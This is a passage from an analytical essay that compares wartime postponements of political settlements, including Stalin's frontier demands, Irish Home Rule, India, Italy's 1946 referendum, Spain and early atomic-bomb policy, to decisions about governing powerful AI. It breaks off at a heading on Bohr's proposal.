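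Roosevelt had another reason, which fits the theory of option value. He wrote that nobody yet knew whether it would be wise to keep Serbs and Croats apart. He suggested early plebiscites, with second or even third votes much later. This would have been a provisional settlement of the kind Koremenos studied.

By March 1942 he had turned these ideas into a policy. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Acting Secretary of State* records how Sumner Welles, who held that post, explained it to General Sikorski, the prime minister of Poland's government in exile. The United States would approve no secret treaties during the war. The Allies should fix borders only after victory, following the Atlantic Charter, an August 1941 statement in which Roosevelt and Churchill opposed territorial changes against the wishes of the people concerned. Meanwhile, the United States would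 be glad to hear what each ally wanted. Sikorski agreed completely, although his country would lose more from the delay than almost any other.

Everyone also wanted to hold the alliance together and keep Stalin from making a separate peace with Hitler, but Britain and the United States disagreed about how. British diplomats remembered that Stalin had made a pact with Hitler after Britain refused to concede the Baltic states in 1939, so they wanted to give him what he asked for. Eden, the foreign secretary, saw recognizing Soviet claims as a substitute for military help that Britain could not provide. Roosevelt preferred to offer military help. Sikorski thought a separate peace was very unlikely, because Stalin was fighting for his regime's survival.

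### Stalin's demand and the treaty of May 1942

Stalin had presented his claims to Eden in Moscow in December 1941, when German troops were about fifty miles away. According to Padvaiskas's *World War II Russian-American Relations and the Baltic States* (1982), Stalin wanted recognition of the frontiers the Soviet Union had held when Germany attacked that June. These frontiers took in the Baltic states, eastern Poland and parts of Finland and Romania, all of which he had taken while he was Hitler's partner. He would accept British bases in Norway, Denmark and Belgium. He was willing to leave the Polish border for later but insisted on the Baltic states.

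Stalin had tried to make a separate bargain with Sikorski earlier that month. Poland would receive East Prussia if it accepted Soviet sovereignty over the Baltic states and a slight change to its own eastern border. Sikorski replied that Poland could make no such agreement until the war was won. Stalin asked whether he would sign at least "a very little agreement", then dropped the subject.

Churchill at first told Eden that frontiers had to wait for the peace conference. By March 1942, after a series of defeats, he had changed his mind. In *Mr S M Bruce High Commissioner in the United Kingdom*, Bruce (1942), Australia's representative in London, reported that the remaining problem was getting the United States to agree, or at least to let Britain go ahead alone.

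As a compromise, the British suggested that Stalin could have either military bases in the Baltic states or control over their defence and foreign policy. All three countries had already signed treaties in the autumn of 1939 that allowed Soviet bases in return for a promise to respect their political systems, but the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer.

In April, when Britain seemed determined to sign the treaty, Roosevelt asked that the inhabitants at least be free to leave. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, feared that even this request would make the United States a partner in a "Baltic Munich". Welles answered in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to the Assistant Secretary of State* that the president was "utterly opposed" to the treaty and had made the request only on humanitarian grounds.

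Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, then threatened to disown the treaty in public. Eden offered the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, a substitute that the American ambassador had helped to draft and that left out frontiers. They signed this twenty-year alliance on 26 May. Molotov went on to Washington to ask for a landing in Western Europe large enough to draw off 40 German divisions, a request Cross recorded in *Memorandum of Conference Held at the White House*. Roosevelt let him tell Stalin to expect a second front that year, but the Allies did not land in northern France until June 1944.

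Padvaiskas credits the American threat and the hint of a second front with changing Soviet minds. Stalin had another reason, which became public only after the Cold War. On 24 May he telegraphed Molotov that a treaty without frontiers left the Soviet Union free to act, and that force would decide where the frontiers lay. He had stopped asking for a signed agreement on them because he would not need one if he won. The Americans thought they had kept the question open for a peace conference, but Stalin expected the Red Army to settle it.

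### How the armies decided

Sikorski had already noticed that Soviet officials treated Poland differently depending on how the war was going. He told Welles that they became overbearing after the Soviet victories in January and February 1942, and easier to deal with a few weeks later, when they needed Western help against the next German offensive. They needed less of that help after the Soviet victory at Stalingrad in early 1943.

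Roosevelt adjusted quickly. In March 1943 he told Eden that the Soviet Union would be in the Baltic states after the war and "none of us can force them to get out". He thought that recognising this might win concessions elsewhere. A month later Stalin broke off relations with the Polish government in exile after it asked the Red Cross to investigate the graves at Katyn of thousands of Polish officers, whom the Soviet secret police had murdered.

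The three leaders met at Tehran that winter. On 1 December Roosevelt asked Stalin for a private talk, which Roosevelt's interpreter, Charles Bohlen, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Minutes*. Roosevelt said that he might have to run for re-election in 1944 and did not want to lose the votes of six or seven million Polish Americans. He agreed that both of Poland's borders should move west, but said he could not take part publicly in such a decision. He joked that he did not intend to go to war over the Baltic states, and asked only for some expression of the people's will there, some day. Stalin refused international supervision of any vote and would not promise a public statement about elections. Padvaiskas points out that Roosevelt had now given up his leverage in return for only goodwill.

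Later that day the three leaders used a map to discuss the border, with no Poles present. According to the minutes in Teaching American History's *Tehran Conference* (1943), Churchill offered to present a reasonable formula to the Polish government in exile and tell it that this was probably the best it could get. He said that if it refused, Britain would be "through with them". Stalin said he could accept the Curzon Line, a border Britain had proposed in 1920, if he also received the German port of Königsberg.

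The question of Poland's territory officially stayed open. Early in 1944 Eden told the House of Commons that Britain did not recognise any changes to Polish territory since the war began, as TIME reported. By then the postponement concealed a concession that Poland's allies had already made, so Polish ministers and Polish-American voters did not know there was a decision to fight.

Churchill flew to Moscow in October 1944. Roosevelt could not come, but in *The President to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman)* he reminded Stalin that there was "literally no question, political or military" in which the United States had no interest. Churchill nevertheless wrote down percentages of influence for five countries and passed the paper to Stalin. Eden and Molotov haggled over the percentages for the next two days.

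| Country | Soviet share in Churchill's note | After the haggling | Troops there in October 1944 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 90% | Soviet | Communist rule |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 80% | Soviet | Communist rule |
| Hungary | 50% | 80% | Soviet, advancing against German and Hungarian forces | Communist rule |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% | Tito's partisans, with Soviet troops in the east | Communist rule, but a break with Stalin in 1948 |
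| Greece | 10% | 10% | British, landing that month | Civil war, then a non-communist government |

Molotov told Eden that Hungary's figure had to change because the Red Army had suffered heavy losses there and would not understand an equal split, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944). Hi-story Lessons' *The Moscow Percentages Agreement* notes that Romania's figure reflected the existing situation, since the Red Army had already occupied the country.

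Greece is the strongest example in favor of making a bargain. The International Churchill Society notes that Stalin kept to the deal even when fighting broke out between Greek communists and the government in December 1944. But *Churchill returns to Moscow* mentions evidence that he had already decided not to intervene in Greece, and British soldiers were in Athens by the time of the fighting. We cannot use the table to separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of the troops, because the agreed terms matched the troop positions almost everywhere.

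The list did not include Poland, where Stalin had sponsored a rival administration in Lublin since July 1944. That autumn the Germans crushed an uprising in Warsaw by the resistance army loyal to the Polish government in exile, while Soviet forces stood across the river. In early January 1945 Stalin recognised the Lublin group as Poland's government, a month before the Allied leaders were to discuss the matter at Yalta. Stalin (1945) told Churchill he hoped events would show that the recognition was in the Allies' common interest.

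When the Allied leaders met at Yalta, the Red Army held nearly all of Poland and was about forty miles from Berlin. The American delegation hoped to keep Lwów and its oil fields Polish, as its proposals in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945) show, but both went to the Soviet Union. Two letters Roosevelt wrote to Stalin during the conference, in a collection at the Marxists Internet Archive (1945), help explain why he did not push harder. In one he wrote that he was "greatly disturbed" by the lack of agreement on Poland's government, and in the other he asked for American air bases in the Soviet Far East for use against Japan.

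The three leaders agreed to add other Poles to the Lublin government and to hold free elections. Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, complained that the Russians could stretch the wording as far as they liked. Roosevelt replied that it was the best he could do for Poland. The communists held a rigged election in January 1947.

### Germany's forty-five-year wait

At Tehran, all three leaders wanted to break Germany up. Roosevelt proposed five self-governing states, with the Ruhr, the Saar, Hamburg and the Kiel Canal under international control. Stalin preferred this to Churchill's plan to join southern Germany to a Danubian confederation, and they sent the question to a commission. By the summer of 1945, none of them was still pursuing a breakup. Roosevelt had also briefly supported a plan to strip Germany of its heavy industry, then dropped it. Waiting gave the Allies time to abandon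 some bad ideas, as the theory of option value would predict.

Allied negotiators agreed in September 1944 on the zones that each army would occupy, before any of the armies had advanced far into Germany. By the end of the war in Europe, American troops were more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone in some places. Churchill wanted to keep them there until Stalin gave way on other matters. Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, withdrew them in early July 1945, and Western troops moved into their sectors of Berlin, which the Red Army had captured.

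In this case, armies moved to comply with an early agreement. It helped that each side held land the other wanted and that both could hand it over within the same few days, so neither had to rely on the other to keep a promise years later.

The Allies left the larger questions to a peace conference that never met. At Potsdam, where Truman received news of the first successful atomic bomb test, they put Germany's eastern lands under Polish administration until a final settlement. Millions of Germans had to leave, and Poles moved in. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* records that Maxim Litvinov, the former Soviet foreign minister, told an American journalist a year later that each side wanted a unified Germany under its own control, and that the country would obviously split in two. Germany split into two states in 1949, and the four powers did not sign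 a final settlement until September 1990.

The Polish border was officially provisional for forty-five years, but after the first two or three, the people who had moved there made it very hard to change. Temporary rules for running a powerful AI system could also become hard to change before a proper settlement is reached.

### Would an earlier bargain have held?

Sir Stafford Cripps, Britain's departing ambassador in Moscow, thought the West should have settled the frontiers at once. In early 1942 he told the American diplomat Thurston that without a settlement, the Soviet government might increase its demands, make its own deals with Poland and Turkey, or withhold its help against Japan until it got its terms (*The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*).

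The events of the next three years seem to support him. Stalin had spoken to Sikorski of a slight border change, but in 1945 Poland lost nearly half of its pre-war territory, though it gained German land in the west. The Western powers also had more to offer in 1942, when the Soviet Union badly needed their supplies.

But the early offer to Poland may not have been sincere. Within two weeks of making it, Stalin gave Eden a draft protocol that set Poland's eastern border at the Curzon Line, a large change. Hull expected that a concession on the Baltic states would make later demands harder to resist once the Soviet Union was in a stronger position. Welles and Sikorski agreed, and predicted that Stalin would next claim Bessarabia, Bukovina and eastern Poland. When asked in 1946 whether granting every current Soviet demand would ease the tension, Litvinov replied that the West would then face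 the "next series of demands".

The forecast that Stalin's demands would grow came true even though nobody had signed the frontier treaty. He took Bessarabia, northern Bukovina and eastern Poland. He did not get Iran or the Dardanelles, also on Sikorski's list, where governments with American support resisted him. His strength seems to have determined his demands more than any earlier concession did.

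Stalin's record of keeping promises is mixed. He broke the Baltic treaties of 1939 and the Yalta promise of free Polish elections. He kept the agreement on German zones, and he entered the war against Japan exactly three months after Germany's surrender, within the time he had promised at Yalta. He stood to gain territory by entering the war, and he would have forfeited Saxony and Thuringia by breaking the agreement on zones. A promise to leave Poland alone offered him no such gain, and the West could hardly punish him for breaking it.

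An early promise with a poor chance of holding could still have been better than waiting. In the earlier example, waiting is better if the chance of still being able to decide later is more than 70 per cent of the chance that an early promise holds. If there was only a one in five chance that Stalin would keep a promise on Poland, waiting was better only if the West had more than a 14 per cent chance of still deciding the matter later, and by 1944 it probably had less. This calculation leaves out what the West would have given up for the promise. The British wanted to trade the independence of three countries for Soviet assurances, and that concession would have taken effect whether or not Stalin kept his side of the bargain.

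The West might have done better to seek guarantees that did not depend on Stalin's word, such as Western observers inside Poland before the Red Army arrived, or the option to cut off supplies if he broke the terms. But the Red Army was fighting most of the German army, so cutting off its supplies would have hurt the West too. The West already needed Stalin in 1942, perhaps more than it did later.

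Padvaiskas thinks Roosevelt's mistake was not the refusal of 1942 but giving way at Tehran, in the belief that Stalin would be satisfied with minimal concessions and then cooperate. A firmer American position would not have removed Soviet troops. But the United States never publicly accepted the annexation of the Baltic states, and their legal claim to statehood survived until they regained independence in 1991. Postponing recognition in this way had few drawbacks and helped preserve that claim, though it did nothing for the people who lived under Soviet rule in the meantime.

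### Who needed whom

The new financial institutions would have been of little use to the United States without other members. Britain lost most of the arguments at Bretton Woods, but it could still have refused to join, so Washington had to give it reasons to join. The same was true of the great powers at Dumbarton Oaks. The political scientist John Ikenberry sees institutions like these as a way for a leading state to make its power acceptable to weaker ones, and their acceptance matters only to a leader that wants their cooperation.

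Stalin did not need anyone's cooperation to control Poland. The Western governments could withhold recognition, loans and goodwill, but they were still asking for his help against Japan and wanted the Soviet Union in the United Nations. The Polish government in exile could only refuse to sign an agreement, and Stalin found other Poles who were willing to sign.

Finland shows that a defeated country could keep more if it still had the means to resist. It had fought alongside Germany, and in September 1944 it accepted an armistice that required it to give up territory and a naval base and pay heavy reparations. But its army was still in the field and had stopped a major Soviet offensive that summer. Stalin did not occupy the country, and it remained a democracy.

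Timing mattered mostly because it changed what each side could refuse. Italy's allies made their promise early, but they no longer needed Italian soldiers when the time came to keep it. A country that supplies chipmaking machines to the leader in an AI race could bargain as Britain did in 1944, but only while the leader needed the machines. After that, its position would be closer to that of the Polish government in London, which had around 200,000 soldiers under Western command at the end of the war but none of them in Poland.

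## Constitutional questions postponed during war: Ireland, India, Italy and Spain

Partners inside a single country or empire have also agreed to fight first and decide later who would rule. Their assurances about that later decision differed a great deal. Irish nationalists had a law that Parliament passed and suspended on the same day. It specified what they would get but not when. Indians had a declaration that let the British decide both what they would get and when. Italian monarchists and republicans left the outcome open but agreed on who would decide it and how. In Spain, by contrast, the parties defending the Republic could not agree to wait.

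### Ireland: two promises that conflicted

Home Rule meant an Irish parliament for domestic affairs, with foreign policy and defence left to Westminster. John Redmond's Irish Parliamentary Party held the balance of power in the House of Commons after the election of December 1910. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, agreed to Home Rule in exchange for the party's support, according to Dáil 100's *The 1918 General Election*. By the summer of 1914 the Home Rule bill had passed the Commons in three sessions, so the House of Lords could no longer stop it.

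Most Protestants in the northern province of Ulster rejected rule from Dublin. Their leader, Edward Carson, had organised the Ulster Volunteers, a private army that promised to resist it by force. The government drafted an amending bill to let parts of Ulster stay out for a time, but a conference at Buckingham Palace in July failed to reach agreement. As war approached, the parties postponed the argument on the understanding that none of them would be disadvantaged by the delay.

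They soon disagreed about what that meant. In the parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard (1914), Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, proposed freezing the bill where it stood, keeping the government's power to pass it over the Lords' objections, and postponing the next election if necessary. Asquith objected that nobody knew when the war would end, and that the Irish would be exchanging a certainty for "unendurable suspense". He chose to pass the law and suspend it. The *Suspensory Act, 1914* (1914) delayed Home Rule for twelve months or, if the war was still going on then, until a date the government would choose, no later than the end of the war.

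Asquith also promised an amending bill for Ulster before Home Rule could start, and called the use of force against Ulster "absolutely unthinkable". Nationalists therefore had a statute that covered the whole of Ireland, and unionists had the prime minister's word that they would not be forced to accept it. Bonar Law pointed out that Asquith had previously promised to deal with the amending bill before Home Rule became law, and asked whether the new pledge was any stronger than the one Asquith was breaking. Bonar Law predicted that the government would find it had gained no more than "a scrap of paper", and his party walked out.

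Redmond accepted the delay partly because he was counting on the war to create a better option than any he had in 1914. He wanted a parliament for all of Ireland but did not want any county forced into it, and he admitted that these aims were incompatible for the moment. But he expected Catholics and Protestants to fight side by side in France and come home ready to agree.

The war changed who had to keep the promises. In May 1915 Asquith brought Conservatives and unionists into a coalition, so he no longer depended on Redmond's votes. 1914-1918-online's *Easter Rising (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2014) says that heavy losses among Irish units and growing fears of conscription damaged the Irish Party's credibility. Carson's position improved. His Volunteers became a division of the British army, and History Ireland's *Carson in British politics* says he played a major part in bringing down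 Asquith's coalition in late 1916.

At Easter 1916, about 1,600 republicans seized buildings in Dublin. The army defeated them within a week and shot fifteen of their leaders over the following days. John Dillon, Redmond's deputy, told the Commons that the government was washing out "our whole life work in a sea of blood", as Century Ireland recounts. According to Dáil 100, the long suspension of Home Rule helped create the conditions for the Rising. The suspension can't be the whole explanation, because some of the organisers had decided on a rebellion by September 1914, when it had barely begun.

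The Rising frightened the government into trying to settle the question during the war. David Lloyd George negotiated separately with Carson and Redmond, and both accepted a plan to start Home Rule with six Ulster counties left out. In *Letter from David Lloyd George to Edward Carson, 29 May 1916*, Lloyd George (1916) assured Carson that when the provisional period ended Ulster would not merge with the rest of Ireland "whether she wills it or not". The nationalists thought they had agreed to a temporary arrangement. In Hansard (1916), a nationalist speaker says they never imagined the question was to be "foreclosed and settled now", and that they had insisted on keeping all their seats at Westminster as proof that it was not. According to Century Ireland, the deal collapsed once the two sides discovered they had been given different assurances.

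In 1918 the government, desperate for soldiers, tied Home Rule to conscription. Lloyd George, by then prime minister, called this his "dual policy" (Murphy, 2016, *Walter Long and the making of the Government of Ireland Act, 1919–20*). Nationalists of every kind united against it, and the government never enforced conscription in Ireland. That December, Sinn Féin, which wanted complete independence and refused to sit at Westminster, won 73 of the 105 Irish seats, the same number Redmond's party had won in 1910.

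The suspended law still forced the government to do something, because it would take effect when the last peace treaty was ratified unless Parliament acted first, as Bonar Law confirmed (Hansard, 1919). In December 1919 Lloyd George told the Commons that "no section in Ireland" wanted the 1914 Act any more and that its finances would not work. Although he was giving up the statute, he still treated Asquith's spoken promise to Ulster as binding (Hansard, 1919). Ulster unionists had been armed in 1914, had friends in the cabinet from 1915, and by 1919 could rely on a coalition dominated by Conservatives. The nationalists who had accepted the statute had lost their voting strength in Parliament and then their support among the electorate.

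The historian Cormac Moore describes in *The Government of Ireland Act 1920* how a committee under the unionist Walter Long drafted the replacement without consulting any nationalists. It did consult James Craig, the leading Ulster unionist. The new Act created two parliaments, and the northern one covered six counties instead of Ulster's nine because unionists doubted that they could dominate a larger area. In the south, every candidate for the new parliament stood unopposed. Sinn Féin took 124 of the 128 seats, but its members ignored the parliament. Mulvagh notes in *Irish Home Rule* that Home Rule took effect only in Northern Ireland, where most people had opposed it. The rest of the island fought a guerrilla war until July 1921 and became the Irish Free State in 1922.

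The treaty that ended that war also postponed the question of the border. A commission would redraw it according to the inhabitants' wishes, as far as economics and geography allowed, but the treaty did not provide for a vote. Moore points out that London had been withholding government services from Belfast, which gave the Irish negotiators some leverage that they seem not to have noticed. A month before they signed the treaty, London agreed to transfer the services. The two governments shelved the commission's report in 1925, and the border has stayed where it was.

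A Labour MP in Hansard's *Government of Ireland Bill* thought that starting Home Rule in 1914 would have settled the whole Irish question, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Government of Ireland Act* says most people in Ireland would have welcomed it then. But the Home Rule Act as written covered Ulster, where the Volunteers were ready to fight, so starting immediately might have brought civil war. Waiting may have prevented that, but when the war ended, the moderate nationalists with whom Britain had made the bargain had almost no seats left.

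A law on the control of AI could also take effect on a set date unless legislators replaced it. This would make it harder for them to forget the question, but whoever held power on that date could still change the law.

### India: a promise the British could measure for themselves

About a million Indian soldiers served overseas in the First World War. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, announced that Britain would gradually develop self-governing institutions there, leading to "responsible government" within the empire. The British would decide the timing and size of each step. The declaration set no deadline and gave Indians no way to object if the steps were too small.

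Earlier that year, an imperial conference in London had also put off reworking the empire's constitution until a special conference after the war. It resolved that the Dominions (Canada, Australia and other self-governing countries) and India should have a voice in foreign policy. The special conference never met. The Dominions still gained full legislative independence by 1931, because they already had their own parliaments and armies. India had been promised the same conference but was still without legislative independence in 1931.

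Victory made Indian cooperation less urgent. In March 1919 the government passed the Rowlatt Act over the opposition of the elected Indian members of its legislative council. The Act extended wartime powers to detain people without trial or try them without a jury. Mohandas Gandhi, who had helped recruit soldiers the year before, called for a nationwide strike. On 13 April troops in Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd and killed 379 people by the official count. Indian estimates were much higher.

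The promised reform came that December. In the provinces, ministers responsible to elected councils took over subjects such as education, health and agriculture, but British governors kept control of the police, the courts and most of the money. The viceroy, who ran the central government, still answered only to London. Roughly five million of the about 250 million people in British India could vote.

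It is hard to say whether Britain broke its promise. Ministers could describe the 1919 Act as the first of the gradual steps they had announced, and it provided for a review after ten years. Many Indians who had supported the war had expected far more, but nothing in the declaration could prove them right. The review began early, in 1927, and the British appointed a commission with no Indian members to carry it out.

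These memories affected the next wartime offer. In 1939 the viceroy took India into the Second World War without consulting its elected leaders, and the provincial governments run by the Indian National Congress, the largest nationalist party, resigned. In March 1942, after Japan had captured Singapore and Rangoon, Churchill sent Sir Stafford Cripps to Delhi to negotiate a deal. Cripps had just been urging Britain to settle the Soviet frontiers without delay.

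Cripps offered much more than Montagu had. As soon as the fighting ended, Indians would elect a body to write a constitution for a new dominion, which could leave the Commonwealth if it wished. Any province could stay out of the dominion. In the meantime, Britain would keep control of defence. Congress refused, mainly because it wanted real power in the wartime government and disliked letting provinces opt out. The Muslim League refused because the offer did not clearly promise a separate Muslim state. After 1919, it was reasonable for Congress to want some power immediately as a guarantee that Britain would hand over the rest.

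That August, Congress demanded that the British leave at once. The government arrested its leaders, put down a widespread revolt, and kept many of them in prison until 1945. Meanwhile, the Muslim League could organise freely, and in the elections after the war it won every seat reserved for Muslims in the central assembly.

India became independent on 15 August 1947, about two years after the war ended, partly because Britain kept its promise and partly because power had shifted away from Britain since it made that promise in 1942. Britain owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies and services, its conscripts wanted to go home, and sailors of the Royal Indian Navy had mutinied in 1946. The new Labour government favoured independence, but even one that did not would have struggled to hold the country. A decisive lead in AI would shift power towards the side that made the promise,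 as victory had in 1918, so the 1919 reform is the closer parallel.

The question of whether India would be one country or two was also postponed, and the outcome was much worse. A British lawyer, Cyril Radcliffe, had about five weeks to draw the new borders, and the authorities published them two days after independence. Up to 15 million people fled or moved, and estimates of the dead run from a few hundred thousand to two million. An earlier negotiation might not have prevented partition, but it would have left more time to prepare for it.

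### Italy: an agreement on how to decide

In September 1943 Italy surrendered to the Allies, and Germany occupied most of the country. King Victor Emmanuel III, who had made Mussolini prime minister in 1922 and dismissed him in July 1943, fled south with his new prime minister, Marshal Badoglio. Six anti-Fascist parties refused to serve under a king who had worked with Fascism for two decades, but the Allies wanted a government with broad support.

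The two sides compromised in April 1944. The king agreed to hand his powers to his son Umberto once Rome was free, and the parties joined the government on condition that an elected assembly would decide after the war whether Italy should remain a monarchy. The US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Italy (Kirk)* (1945) described this as a specific pledge on which the parties had taken office.

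Umberto and the new prime minister, Ivanoe Bonomi, turned the truce into law three weeks after the liberation of Rome. Under their decree (Normattiva, *Decreto-legge luogotenenziale 25 giugno 1944, n. 151*, 1944), the people would elect a constituent assembly by universal, direct and secret vote after the country was liberated. Ministers had to swear on their honour to do nothing before then that would prejudice the answer to the constitutional question. The decree also let the cabinet make laws until there was a new parliament.

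Combining these clauses made the promise harder to break. The US State Department noticed that the cabinet's power to legislate rested on the same decree as the promised vote. Anyone who rejected the promise would have cast doubt on every law the government had made since the decree. The oath also gave the government a reason to refuse proposals that would have tilted the result, such as the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti's for a three-man regency.

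The Allies wanted the constitutional question left alone while they were fighting in Italy. When Roosevelt urged Churchill to accept Bonomi's government, he mentioned its pledge to postpone the question until the end of the war (US State Department, *The Department of State to the British Embassy*, 1944). Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, said that the Italian government had accepted the Allies' view that nothing could be decided until the whole country was free to express an opinion (Hansard, 1944).

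The procedure changed before anyone used it. Umberto wanted a referendum, perhaps because he expected to do better with voters than with party politicians, while the left wanted the assembly to decide. In *Il primo semestre 1946 e la transizione costituzionale italiana*, the constitutional lawyer Fulco Lanchester (2026) explains that Alcide De Gasperi, the next prime minister but one, had his own reason to prefer a referendum, because his Christian Democrats might have split dangerously over the monarchy. The compromise was to hold the referendum and the assembly election on the same day, so that the people chose the form of state and the assembly wrote the constitution. Three members of the commission that examined the plan objected, but the main parties accepted it.

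The revised rules, in Normattiva's *Decreto legislativo luogotenenziale 16 marzo 1946, n. 98* (1946), covered either result. If the republic won, the prime minister would act as head of state until the assembly, as its first act, elected a provisional one. If the monarchy won, Umberto would stay until the new constitution took effect. The assembly had to meet on the twenty-second day after the election and finish within eight months, which it could extend to twelve. Civil servants and soldiers, many of whom had sworn loyalty to the king, had to pledge on their honour to respect the result.

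On 9 May, less than four weeks before the vote, Victor Emmanuel abdicated and Umberto became king. Most of the governing parties regarded this as a breach of the truce and complained loudly, but they went ahead with the vote. De Gasperi and Togliatti signed the decree that gave Umberto his new title.

On 2 June 1946, 89 per cent of registered voters took part, and the republic won with 54.3 per cent of the valid votes. Monarchists challenged the count. The decree required a majority of those voting, and about 1.5 million people had cast blank or invalid ballots. But the republic's 12.7 million votes were still 51 per cent of all ballots. The highest court delayed its final announcement until 18 June. De Gasperi had already used the decree to become acting head of state on the provisional figures, and Umberto left for exile on 13 June. In Naples, which had voted heavily for the king, a crowd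 attacked the Communist party's offices and a gunfight followed, but the violence did not spread.

Several things helped the truce to hold. Nobody could deny that liberation had happened, and the vote came about thirteen months later, before either side could entrench itself. Both sides could hope to win the vote, and neither could expect an easy victory by force, because many left-wing partisans had kept their weapons while the regular army and police had sworn loyalty to the crown.

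Allied troops were still in Italy. In January 1946 the American ambassador, Alexander Kirk, pressed De Gasperi to hold the elections, according to Lanchester. The Allies could have punished either side for seizing power, and neither side could have removed them. A winner with a decisive advantage in AI would face no such outside power.

The question was fairly easy to put to a vote because it had only two answers and the losers could still compete for seats in parliament. Still, the arrangement also survived the difficult start of the Cold War. In May 1947 De Gasperi formed a government without the Communists and Socialists, but the assembly, where all these parties sat, approved the constitution that December. Lanchester finds that the break changed the parties' tactics on particular articles but not the constitution's overall design.

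### Spain: the war or the revolution first

In July 1936 part of the Spanish army rebelled against the Republic's elected government. Workers' militias helped to defeat the rising in Barcelona and became the strongest force in the city. Most of their members belonged to the CNT, an anarchist federation of trade unions. Its leaders chose to share power with the other parties rather than take it alone, and planned to wait until they had won the war to carry out their full programme. The CNT's members took over factories, trams and farms anyway.

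The coalition soon quarrelled about how much more to postpone. The Communists, the middle-class Republicans and many Socialists wanted to win the war first. They argued that winning required a regular army and central control of industry, and that seizing property would frighten small owners and the British and French governments. Many anarchists, along with the POUM, a small Marxist party hostile to Stalin, replied that workers were fighting for the revolution and would fight less hard without it. They also doubted that the government would ever let them resume the revolution once it had rebuilt its police and army.

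Nobody gave the revolutionaries a firm promise. Four anarchists joined the national government in November 1936, and the Catalan government legalised the collectivised firms while bringing them under more official control. The anarchists' real guarantee was their militias, which the government was absorbing into a regular army. Soviet arms began to arrive in October and greatly increased the influence of the Communists, who most wanted to postpone the revolution.

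On 3 May 1937 police tried to take over the Barcelona telephone exchange, which a union committee was running. Anarchists and POUM members fought the police and the Communists in the streets for several days. Estimates of the dead range from about 200 to 500. Anarchist ministers broadcast appeals for a ceasefire. The national government sent in thousands of police and took control of public order in Catalonia. By the end of the summer it had outlawed the POUM and dissolved the anarchist-led council that governed much of Aragon. Soviet agents had also murdered the POUM's leader, Andreu Nin.

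A year later the prime minister, Juan Negrín, published thirteen war aims. One promised a plebiscite on the Republic's legal and social structure as soon as the fighting ended, which on paper was close to what Italy did in 1946. But General Francisco Franco won the war in 1939, so Negrín's promise was never tested. His government's treatment of the POUM is a reason to doubt he would have kept it, though wartime repression doesn't prove he would have cancelled a peacetime vote.

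Franco's side had also postponed a constitutional question, and because it won the war, the promise to settle it later was tested. Many of the generals who chose Franco as leader in September 1936 were monarchists and expected a king to return. One of them, Alfredo Kindelán, drafted a decree that made Franco head of state only while the war lasted. The published version gave him all the powers of the state and left out the time limit. In 1943 a group of senior generals asked him to restore the monarchy, and he refused. Spain got a king again only when Franco died in November 1975, thirty-six years after his victory. The generals could have insisted on the time limit in 1936, when he still needed their support to become leader.

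### The four cases compared

A written procedure was not enough by itself, since the Irish border commission, the Cripps offer and Negrín's plebiscite were all procedures of a kind. Italy's was unusual because both sides had accepted it, its rules covered either result, and an outside power was there to discourage cheating. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most.

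The table applies the four conditions for safe deferral to these cases, treating the war as the race and whoever governed afterwards as the winner. India and Spain each have two rows because each involved two separate bargains.

| Case | What the waiting side had | Could the winner still choose? | Was it willing to keep the bargain? | Did others let the war finish? | Were irreversible steps avoided? |
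|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1914 | A suspended law; for Ulster, a spoken pledge | Only partly: moderate nationalists had lost their voters | To Ulster, yes; to nationalists, no | No: the 1916 Rising | No: the executions of 1916 |
| India, 1917 | A vague pledge | Yes | Only in part | Mostly | Mostly |
| India, 1942 | A detailed offer, which Indian parties refused | Barely: Britain was too weak to stay long | Yes | No: the 1942 revolt | Doubtful: support for partition grew |
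| Italy, 1944 | An agreed procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, despite the abdication |
| Spain, the Republic | A slogan, then a promised plebiscite | Untested: it lost | Untested | No: Barcelona, May 1937 | No: the destruction of the POUM |
| Spain, Franco's side | An expectation that a king would return | Yes | No | Yes | No: Franco took power without a time limit |

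## Decisions about the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1949

The people who postponed those constitutional questions knew what they were putting off, but the officials in charge of the atomic bomb had to decide who could use it, whom to tell and who would control it after the war before they knew whether it would work. The bomb is the closest case to AI because a few people in a secret race expected the result to change the balance of power. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the president in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) that only five people were discussing general policy and international relations. Bush was one of them.

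Bush and Roosevelt had talked "at some length" about control after the war in October 1941, but neither followed it up, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. A year later, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) left it to the president to give instructions on post-war international relations when the time came.

### Quebec: Britain gets a say

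Roosevelt settled the question of what to share with Britain much sooner. British scientists had helped to convince the Americans that a bomb was possible, but in December 1942 he restricted what the two countries shared. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, found that Roosevelt did this partly because he wrongly believed that a treaty obliged Britain to pass American secrets to Moscow. Churchill assured him that Britain would tell the Soviet Union nothing, and the two leaders signed an agreement at Quebec in August 1943.

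The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb under a British code name, Tube Alloys. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Neither would tell a third country about the work unless both agreed. Britain let the American president decide its share of any industrial profits.

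The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, calls the consent clause an amazing concession because it gave a foreign power a veto over an American attack. Less obviously, the clause on information meant that Roosevelt could not tell Stalin about the bomb without getting Churchill's permission or breaking his word. The early settlement between the United States and Britain had therefore made an early settlement with the Soviet Union much harder.

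### Bohr's proposal

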